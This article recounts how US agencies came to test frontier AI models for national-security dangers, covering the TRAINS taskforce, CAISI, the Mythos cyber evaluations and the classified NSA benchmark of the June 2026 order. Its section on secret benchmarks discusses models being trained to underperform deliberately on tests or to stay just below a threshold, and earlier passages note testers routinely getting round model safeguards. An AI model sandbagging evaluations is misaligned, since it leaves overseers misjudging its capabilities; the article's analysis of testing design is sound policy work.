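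The taskforce covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". The last subject went beyond section 3.3, which had not assigned any agency to test whether a commercial model could help with conventional warfare. Members were to jointly develop new benchmarks and other test methods, assess risks and hold red-teaming exercises. The announcement included no budget, timetable or commitment to publish the results.

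Biden's memorandum hadn't publicly called for a group like TRAINS. It did create the AI National Security Coordination Group to harmonise how agencies buy, use and evaluate AI on national security systems. The chief AI officers of the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to lead it, and the memorandum did not name Commerce among its founding departments. Without TRAINS, the institute could have been the companies' main contact in the government but had no regular forum with the agencies that held the relevant classified information.

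Some of the laboratories expected to do hands-on work. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja described the taskforce as a chance for AI safety experts to evaluate models before deployment. Hodas said there was often too little time to understand a new technology's limits before adopting it. A psychologist is a sensible choice for this work because the danger a model poses depends partly on whether a person can understand its advice and act on it.

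The taskforce started two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. He intended to repeal Executive Order 14110, and Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported that this put the institute's future in doubt. TRAINS nevertheless survived the change of government and later added members.

### Open tests with allies, secret tests at home

The institute announced TRAINS on the day the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The institute was inviting other governments to cooperate on AI safety while setting up a domestic group whose work would include tests it couldn't show them.

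The United States was already cooperating closely with Britain. Earlier in 2024 the two governments had agreed to develop tests together and exchange staff, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK AI Safety Institutes to work seamlessly with each other*. The day before the San Francisco meeting, they published the results of their first joint pre-release test, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the two institutes' tests, which covered biology, cyber skills, software development and safeguards, but not nuclear weapons.

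Britain was at least an equal partner in that work. The American institute used 40 publicly available cyber challenges, of which the model solved 32.5%. UK AISI used 47, including 32 that it had developed privately, and the model solved 36% of the challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level. Both institutes found that they could usually get round the safeguards they tested. The American institute published its findings on biology, but UK AISI withheld its own.

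By contrast, Section 3.3 gave allies no part in the classified work. Legal limits on sharing Restricted Data largely explain this for nuclear tests, but not for cyber tests, because those limits don't apply to ordinary classified information and the NSA has long shared intelligence with its British counterpart. Biden could have told the NSA to involve close allies in its tests of AI models, but he left that decision to the agencies.

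Biden was keener on cooperation elsewhere in the memorandum, where he gave the Defense Department 150 days to study whether select allies could develop and use AI jointly with the United States, including suitable ways of testing it at different levels of classification. But the study concerned systems the allies would build or use together, and would not have let the British government see the NSA's results on a commercial model. Foreign governments might also have used the Energy–Commerce agreement, which made Commerce responsible for putting them in touch with the Energy Department, but it is not publicly known whether any did.

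### The deadlines

The day after the memorandum appeared, McKenzie (2024) noted in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* that most of its deadlines would fall after Biden left office. All of the deadlines in section 3.3 did, and the earliest was 21 February 2025, a month after Trump's inauguration.

| Deadline | Who | Task | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | NSA | Ability to run classified cyber tests | None known |
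| 21 February 2025 | Energy Department | Ability to run nuclear and radiological tests | Partly in place through the work on Claude |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | The institute | Pursue tests of two models before release | Reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 |
| 22 April 2025 | The institute | Guidance for developers on testing and managing risks | A draft from July 2024 |
| 22 April 2025 | The institute | Benchmarks or other tests of general abilities | Unclear |
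| 22 April 2025 | Energy Department | First nuclear evaluation of a frontier model | Possibly the tests of Claude |
| 22 May 2025 (210 days) | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | None known |
| 21 July 2025 (270 days) | Energy Department | Pilot project for those tests | None known |
| 21 July 2025 | The institute and the Energy Department | First yearly reports to the president | None known |

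The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists a few other deadlines that Section 3.3 set for research on biology and chemistry. They covered subjects such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and publishing biological AI models responsibly. The last deadline, for guidance on computer-based research in these fields, was in April 2026.

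The institute has the strongest public claim to have met a deadline, though one of the two models it tested might not count on a strict reading. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so the institute had finished that test before it was required to run any. The o1 report came after the memorandum. But the institute only had to pursue the tests, so it could have met the requirement by asking two companies, even if both refused.

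The institute's guidance for developers had to build on a draft NIST had released in July 2024 on managing the risk that people would misuse powerful models, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's analysis. Among other things, the new guidance had to explain how to measure a model's usefulness for biological and chemical weapons, and how to check whether safeguards work. It isn't clear whether the institute finished the guidance by April 2025.

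It is harder to tell whether the Energy Department met the February 2025 deadline. It already had access to Claude in a Top Secret cloud, and in August 2024 it had listed classified cloud-based facilities among the resources it might share with Commerce, so it could probably run some secret tests by then. Biden had asked for more, including tests with Restricted Data and a quick way to bring in other companies' models. The cloud that the NNSA called the first with organisation-wide approval for Secret Restricted Data arrived in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, but a smaller system could have met the requirement earlier without being announced.

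There is even less public evidence about the NSA. Its specialists read the o1 transcripts, which shows that it was helping the institute by the end of 2024, but running systematic classified tests would take much more than that. The NSA may have built the ability to run such tests on time without disclosing it. The agencies may also have finished the chemical and biological roadmap without disclosing it, since they only had to share it with the president's national security adviser. Most of these tasks would have left no public trace even if the agencies had finished them early, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that the work was not done.

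### What survived January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of federal law. The revocation removed the basis for compulsory reporting, so the agencies then depended mostly on companies to report dangerous results voluntarily.

The memorandum stayed in force, although it relied on the revoked order for some of its definitions, including that of a dual-use foundation model. Those definitions probably kept their meaning, because Biden had adopted them as part of the memorandum. The revocation likely hurt the memorandum more politically than legally. Soon after taking office, Trump signed another order telling senior officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Officials working through the deadlines in section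 3.3 were carrying out Biden's plan while the new administration dismantled the rest of his AI policy.

Trump's revocation did not cancel the institute's voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreement between the Energy and Commerce departments rests on powers that Congress gave them, and it runs until August 2029 unless they end it early. Either department can leave with 30 days' notice.

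Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's version outdated. It criticized "ideological mandates" that had slowed the adoption of AI and a dangerous dependence on single suppliers. These objections concern how the government bought and used AI, not the testing of commercial models for danger.

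Section 3.3 is no longer in force, nor is the rest of the October 2024 memorandum. Trump did not address the new memorandum to the Commerce Secretary, and its public text does not mention the institute under either name. The public text also contains no equivalent of the 30-day rule on sharing results, the yearly nuclear assessment or the chemical and biological roadmap. Under the new memorandum, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence are to draw up standard methods for testing AI, at the appropriate classification level. It also provides for red-teaming exercises with willing companies and an AI test range, mainly to secure American AI systems and prepare them for government use. A new classified annex was due within 90 days and may cover more.

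On the public record, the Energy Department's nuclear testing has rested since June 2026 on the department's general legal powers and its agreement with Commerce. The NSA's cyber testing had a firmer basis because Trump had given the agency new instructions in an executive order a few days before the new memorandum.

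## A renamed institute, new company agreements and the Mythos model, January 2025 to May 2026

After Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules in January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute's voluntary agreements were the government's main way of getting early access to frontier models. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

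CAISI kept much of the institute's mission. It would remain the industry's main contact in the government, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. Lutnick added the tasks of comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries and looking for backdoors in foreign ones. He also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", an awkward task for an office that had tested models alongside UK AISI.

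CAISI's evaluations were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick presumably meant risks that testers can show in an experiment today, rather than ones they can only forecast. Biden's memorandum had assigned the institute these three subjects and also models' ability to act on their own. The words "such as" left CAISI free to keep testing for autonomy, and the memorandum requiring it stayed in force for another year. The list also omits nuclear weapons, which Biden had already left to the Energy Department.

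Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie's reading fits classified testing better. CAISI stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month, and kept the company agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce. The Energy Department's agreement with Commerce and the NNSA's work with Anthropic also continued. But CAISI later told the public little about its work, which fits Carvao's reading better.

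### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July, seven weeks after the renaming, the White House published the *2025 AI Action Plan*, which recommended a larger role for CAISI. The plan recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers and agencies with relevant expertise. These risks included cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, which restored the nuclear risks that Lutnick's list had omitted. The plan also recommended that the agencies hire leading AI researchers and keep their national security tests up to date, which would be difficult with CAISI's small budget.

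Biden had assigned classified and unclassified tests to particular agencies and given them deadlines. Trump's plan put CAISI in charge of the whole effort but set no deadlines and did not specify which tests should be classified. This formally gave CAISI a larger role, but it left the NSA and the Energy Department to decide how much classified work they would do, at least until Biden's memorandum lapsed.

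The plan also argued for testing American models because the United States leads in AI, so the risks in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. If the NSA learns in secret that an American model can break into a certain kind of network, it can start defending such networks before a Chinese model catches up. The plan also lists CAISI among the bodies that should collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects. Testing was thus partly a way of gathering intelligence, which gives Washington a reason to want early access even to a model whose developer has excellent safeguards.

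### Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

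One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Developers had fixed both by the time of the announcement. For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that doesn't reveal the contents but can later prove that the company already had the file.

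After finding a flaw, an attacker must turn it into a reliable capability, such as overwriting part of the computer's memory, and then usually combine several such capabilities to take control. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos's ability to do all of this worried them most in Anthropic's internal testing.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the model looking powerful, so it helps that a government body tested it as well. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The British testers also built a simulated company network and asked models to take it over from scratch, in 32 steps that they thought would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish.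 Its results and Anthropic's own can be set beside those of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in real open-source software reproduced, one try at each of 1,507 tasks (Anthropic) | 67% | 83% |
| Distinct Firefox bugs turned into working attacks (Anthropic) | 1 | 4 |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step attack (UK AISI) | 16 | 22 |
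| Complete network takeovers in ten attempts (UK AISI) | 0 | 3 |

With only three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but UK AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The Firefox test was also easier than a real attack, because Anthropic had left out the sandbox that normally contains a compromised browser process.

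Older tests had stopped being useful. Anthropic ran Mythos ten times on each of 35 challenges from public hacking competitions, and it solved every challenge every time. OpenAI's o1 had solved fewer than half of such challenges in the American institute's 2024 test.

### Why cyber risk overtook nuclear risk

Officials have not spelled out much of their reasoning, but the differences between nuclear weapons and cyberattacks explain a good deal of it. The main obstacle to building a bomb is still getting nuclear material, whereas someone attacking a hospital's computers needs only a model, a network connection and a target, and a model like Mythos can carry out much of the attack itself. Far more people would also like to break into a computer than are in a position to build a nuclear weapon.

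The evidence was also easier to judge, because software companies could confirm that the bugs Mythos had found were real. The results of the nuclear tests were still secret.

A filter also works less well for hacking than for nuclear weapons. Anthropic's nuclear classifier could at least aim to separate talk of weapons from talk of power stations, but a request to find security flaws in a program reads the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. For Mythos, the company sorted worrying requests into three groups: those with hardly any innocent use, such as writing computer worms; those with some, such as developing exploits; and those that are mostly innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities. It monitored all three but blocked none, because it had vetted the few organisations that could use the model. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on choosing its customers, and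 a government with its own networks to protect will want a say in that choice.

It also had little time. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small group of companies. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by late June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, was warning that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyber attacks and cyber defence.

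UK AISI measured a great deal without publishing any secrets, and outsiders could read its results. But it also warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart, and it planned to build networks with active monitoring and incident response. The NSA could use its knowledge of real intrusions to make such a test much more realistic. It would have good reason to classify that test, because an accurate copy of a government network, including its weaknesses, would help an attacker.

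There is also a conflict of interest, because the NSA wants to use such models itself. The nuclear case did not have this conflict, since nobody at the NNSA wants Claude to design warheads. Anthropic had been discussing Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials before it announced the model.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May, four weeks after the Mythos announcement, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. NIST did not name the earlier partners, but the trade publication MeriTalk identified them as Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed in August 2024. CAISI therefore had agreements with five companies to test models before and after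 release.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased leading models. That is a lot for a small office, but NIST didn't break the total down by company or type of risk. Some models may also have been evaluated more than once, since CAISI tests models both before and after release.

Developers "frequently" gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which keeps refusals from hiding what the models can do. As a result, a government office regularly handles more dangerous versions of these models than paying customers can get.

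NIST says the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Lutnick had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations, so this most likely means that the companies accept tests on closed systems run by other agencies, with CAISI making the arrangements. Officials from across the government may join evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements allow classified tests but don't show that any took place, and NIST did not say whether any of the 40 evaluations were classified.

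On 4 May NIST updated its 2024 announcement to say that the TRAINS taskforce now had participants from "more than 10 agencies". The original summary had named six, counting the Energy Department and its laboratories as one. NIST did not name the new agencies.

All of this was still voluntary. CAISI soon lost the leading role when Trump's order of 2 June gave the NSA the central part in judging cyber capability.

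### Anthropic and the defence department

The government was also buying from the companies it tested. In July 2025 the defence department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for military uses of their models, as Salem noted. Three of CAISI's five partners were military suppliers, and a fourth, Anthropic, had recently been one.

Anthropic's contract led to a public fight. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude on 27 February 2026 and threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not cooperate. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government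 from using Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. OpenAI soon announced that it would supply models for the department's classified network.

Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. District Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. She found no legal basis for branding an American company a potential saboteur because it disagreed with the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026). The news site Tech Digest reported that in April an appeals court in Washington declined to block the designation while it considered the case. Lin ruled for Anthropic again in August, but Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that a separate designation,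 under a different law, was still before the Washington court. Croxton (2026) reported the company's defeat on 25 September in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

Meanwhile, much of the government kept using Claude. TechSpot reported that the military had used it in the January raid in Venezuela and the war with Iran, and that other agencies still had Anthropic's newest models. Lin thought this undercut the claim that the company was a danger to national security.

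### Whether the dispute interrupted testing

Hegseth's order could have stopped the nuclear tests, although it did not mention them. The NNSA had tested Claude in Amazon's Top Secret cloud. Amazon also does business with the military, so the order as worded would have made it choose between the military and Anthropic as customers. But Amazon and Google, another military supplier, were both among Anthropic's Mythos partners in April, less than two weeks after Lin's first ruling.

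The Energy Department also had to review uses of Claude beyond the NNSA's tests. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 staff and a member of TRAINS. The laboratory might therefore use Claude for everyday research and also help test it for danger, and a ban on the product might not distinguish between the two.

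CAISI's part of the work seems to have continued. Its renegotiated agreement with Anthropic was in place by early May. Before announcing Mythos, Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including unnamed government organisations, to evaluate cyber, nuclear and other risks. UK AISI was evidently one of them, at least for cyber. The NNSA may have been another, but Anthropic's description does not establish that any of the government testers were American.

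On 23 June DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA, which belongs to the defence department, had lost access to Mythos 5, a later model, amid the supply-chain dispute. This was the clearest sign of disruption, though it is unclear whether those parts were testing the model or using it in their own work. Anthropic had also just suspended its top models under an export control order, which makes it harder to tell what caused the loss of access.

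Anthropic has reasons both to cooperate with testers and to be wary of them. Good relations with CAISI might help it in Washington while another department is trying to drive it out. But a copy of Claude without safeguards is useful for more than testing, and Anthropic has recently refused to let the military use even the ordinary version for certain purposes. If it suspected that a test copy might be used operationally, it could offer a weaker version or delay delivery, and the testers would learn less.

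The defence department set a deadline of 29 September for removing all Anthropic software from its networks, according to MeriTalk, and had finished about two-thirds of the move to other suppliers by June. The NSA, which is part of the department, would need an exemption or a test system outside those networks to examine Anthropic's models.

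## The June 2026 executive order and the NSA's classified benchmark

President Trump gave the NSA a much larger role in testing AI models on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, he told the agency to help build a classified test of models' hacking ability and gave its director the final say on which models are dangerous enough for early review. He also asked for a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government those models early.

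### The benchmark, the threshold and the label

In section 3(a), Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model the government wants to see early. They were to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (acting through the director of NIST) on both tasks.

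The sentence that gives the NSA director his power is badly drafted because it doesn't specify which determination he makes. It begins "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", but the previous sentence mentions three: where the threshold lies, whether a model crosses it, and when to share an assessment with developers and researchers. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* treats it as the power to define which models are covered. But Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote in a letter of 26 June that the three agencies set the threshold and the NSA director decides when to share assessments (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In practice the director probably controls all three decisions, since his agency has most of the relevant expertise.

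He must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The Commerce Department, which is not on this list, can comment on how the benchmark works, but the order doesn't guarantee it any say about a particular model.

Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, as complaining, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." That is true of a model already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. But the agency can't run its benchmark on an unreleased model unless the developer supplies a copy. The label imposes no duties under the order. Its only other effect under the order is that CISA should, where appropriate, help government agencies and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered models. A company would worry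 more about how officials might use the label under other laws.

### The developer's three options

Section 3(b) describes the voluntary framework. Under it a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

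The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to selected outside organisations. The order calls these "other" trusted partners, which implies that the government is a trusted partner too, but one that gets the model earlier. Trump set no timetable for public release, though news reports and policy analyses often describe the 30 days as coming before it. Breaking Defense, for example, has them running "prior to publication".

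If a developer gives a model to the government on 1 September, to a group of banks and software companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government has it 30 days before the partners but 91 days before the public. The wording doesn't cover a developer that releases a model straight to the public, though officials would presumably count back from the public launch.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still meet the order's terms. The order provides for access only before the partners' release, whereas CAISI's agreements with companies also cover testing afterwards.

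The timetable depends on a planned release, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months without starting the 30-day period. It could ask whether the model is covered, but it is not required to. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to Trump, proposes closing this gap by requiring developers to disclose any sufficiently capable system "no matter the stage of development".

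### Promises to developers

Developers have good reason to worry about handing over an unreleased model, which may be the most valuable thing they own. Trump promised that access would be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The limit on use matters most with testers like the NSA, which might want the model for its own operations. The order leaves the details to the framework. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target. Companies might also face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data.

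Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. The administration's defenders and critics both cite this disclaimer. It prevents officials from using section 3 as their legal basis for stopping a release, but it doesn't limit their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

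Section 5 also states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If a government tester leaked a model, the developer would have to sue under a contract or some other law.

### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft would have given the government much more time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 20 May, described a voluntary framework under which companies would share models at least 90 days before public release and give certain critical infrastructure operators access. Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense.

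The venture capitalist David Sacks reportedly led the opposition. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), he had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March, and he dropped his objections once the window shrank to 30 days. Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

His argument is stronger than it looks from the numbers alone. The draft had a minimum of 90 days and the final order has a maximum of 30, so a company now decides how much of the window to offer. But the draft's period ended at public release, while the final order's ends when the company's partners get the model. If partners have it for two months before the public does, the government can still see it 90 days before public release. Sacks's change saves the most time for a company that wants to launch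 quickly and widely, which is also when defenders have the least time to prepare.

Officials also fought over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be, which held up the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The quarrels continued after the signing. In Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), published on 18 June, sources said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Cairncross and Bessent were two of the main officials who had to deliver the benchmark by August.

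### What a cyber benchmark measures

The NSA has not published its benchmark, but public tests show what the agency had to decide. A tester must choose a set of tasks, such as reproducing a known software flaw, turning it into a working attack, or taking over a simulated network. The tester must also decide which tools the model may use, how long it can work, how many attempts it gets, and whether its safeguards are on, because all of these choices affect the score.

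For example, a model's score depends on how many attempts testers allow. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on any one try scores about 10% if testers count every attempt. If they allow ten tries and count each task it solves at least once, it scores about 65%, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. Either method is reasonable, since a patient attacker can try ten times, but one who sets off an alarm at the first failure may not get another chance. A 50% threshold would cover this model only if testers allowed ten tries.

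Luck can also affect the result for a model near the threshold. Suppose the NSA labels any model that takes over a test network in at least half of its attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% should not get the label, but if the testers make only ten attempts, it has a 37% chance of succeeding five or more times. With 100 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least 50 times is under 3%. Long hacking tests are expensive, so the testers may make only a few attempts.

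Trump told the agencies to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, which is sensible because cyber tests quickly become too easy for new models. A month after UK AISI first tested Mythos, a newer version took over the institute's simulated company network in six of ten attempts, up from three (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also completed the institute's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyber skills, so that test can no longer distinguish a model that barely reaches the top score from one that is far more dangerous.

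Even a hard, up-to-date benchmark measures only what a model can do under test conditions. The harm from a release also depends on the safeguards, who gets access and how well the likely victims defend themselves. Officials can use a score to identify a model that deserves attention, but they still have to judge whether it is safe to release.

### For and against a secret benchmark

Developers can't train a model to pass, or deliberately fail, a test they have never seen. Deliberate failure is a bigger concern here than with most benchmarks because a high score brings government attention. A company that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do badly on them while leaving its general hacking skill almost intact. If it knew the threshold, it could keep its model just below it. A realistic test might also contain unpatched software flaws that attackers could use if the test were public.

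Secrecy also hides mistakes. Testers might misconfigure a network so that a model gets in too easily, or use a task whose answer is in its training data. Outside researchers regularly find such problems in public benchmarks, but they could not do so here, and the developer might not see the score or the transcript. People outside the government also can't check whether officials apply the same threshold to a company they like and one they are fighting in court.

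In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some technical detail should stay classified but argues that the rules around it need not be. She notes that American export controls have for decades used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a designation, the standard of evidence, and the procedure the NSA director follows. A developer could then predict before training ends whether its model would need a review.

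The comparison is imperfect because a company can read the length of an encryption key off a design but has to test a model to learn how well it hacks. The nearest equivalent is the amount of computing used in training, which Biden's 2023 order used for its public threshold. De Mooy concedes that this is only a rough screen, because companies can stay below a compute limit or improve a model cheaply after the main training run. The agencies could still publish a plain description, such as "can take over a defended company network without human help", without revealing any tasks. Developers would then be uncertain about borderline cases but not about most models. The strong case for keeping the tasks secret applies much less to the rule as a whole.

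### What changed from Biden's design

Trump kept one part of Biden's October 2024 memorandum, the NSA's role in classified cyber testing, and built the new process around it.

| | October 2024 memorandum | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Lead on cyber tests | The institute for unclassified tests, the NSA for classified ones | Treasury, NSA and CISA design the benchmark; the NSA director has the final say |
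| Other dangers | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; models acting on their own | None |
| Role of the institute, now CAISI | Main contact for developers | No role by name; the agencies consult NIST's director on the design |
| Models in scope | A public definition | A secret threshold |
| Sharing of results | With the institute within 30 days, where secrecy rules allowed | With developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
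| Early access for outside organisations | No provision | Government and developer choose trusted partners together |

Despite the order's narrower scope, the Energy Department and CAISI can still test models for other dangers under their own agreements. But a model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model under the order, even if it were excellent at designing pathogens.

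It is also doubtful whether the agencies had the staff for the job. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the administration had cut CISA's workforce by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The center thought the Treasury knew the threats to banks but lacked the expertise to lead on AI. Trump provided no new money, so the agencies had to pay for the benchmark from their existing budgets. The order did not mention CAISI, which was already testing frontier models.

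### The limits on CAISI

A week after the order, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models internally and work with other agencies. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

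In May, the Commerce Department removed the web pages on CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

In his letter, Budd asked Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He supported the NSA's role but argued that public findings help researchers and companies, and he cited CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These reports are the hardest to justify stopping, because anyone can download DeepSeek's open models and test them. Withholding CAISI's findings therefore keeps little from an adversary and deprives American businesses of a warning.

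### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but Trump had not ordered the framework to be kept secret. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

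Officials went through the document with companies at the White House the next day. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, lists Meta, Nvidia and the three companies that had seen the draft among those present. Companies that were not invited did not learn what it contained. The document was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed what it covered among the things the public did not know.

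Most of what is known comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

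This definition doesn't match the order, in which Trump asked for a threshold of cyber capability and did not distinguish between open and closed models. A fixed threshold would also keep covering a model after its rivals overtook it, whereas a model can stop being state-of-the-art within months. The classified benchmark may determine what counts as a national security risk under the framework, but this is unclear from the public accounts.

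Leaving out open models has an obvious drawback, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But a voluntary American process could do little about Chinese open models. The consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool" for them. The exclusion matters more for American developers of open models, some of whom told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer closed products with apparent government approval.

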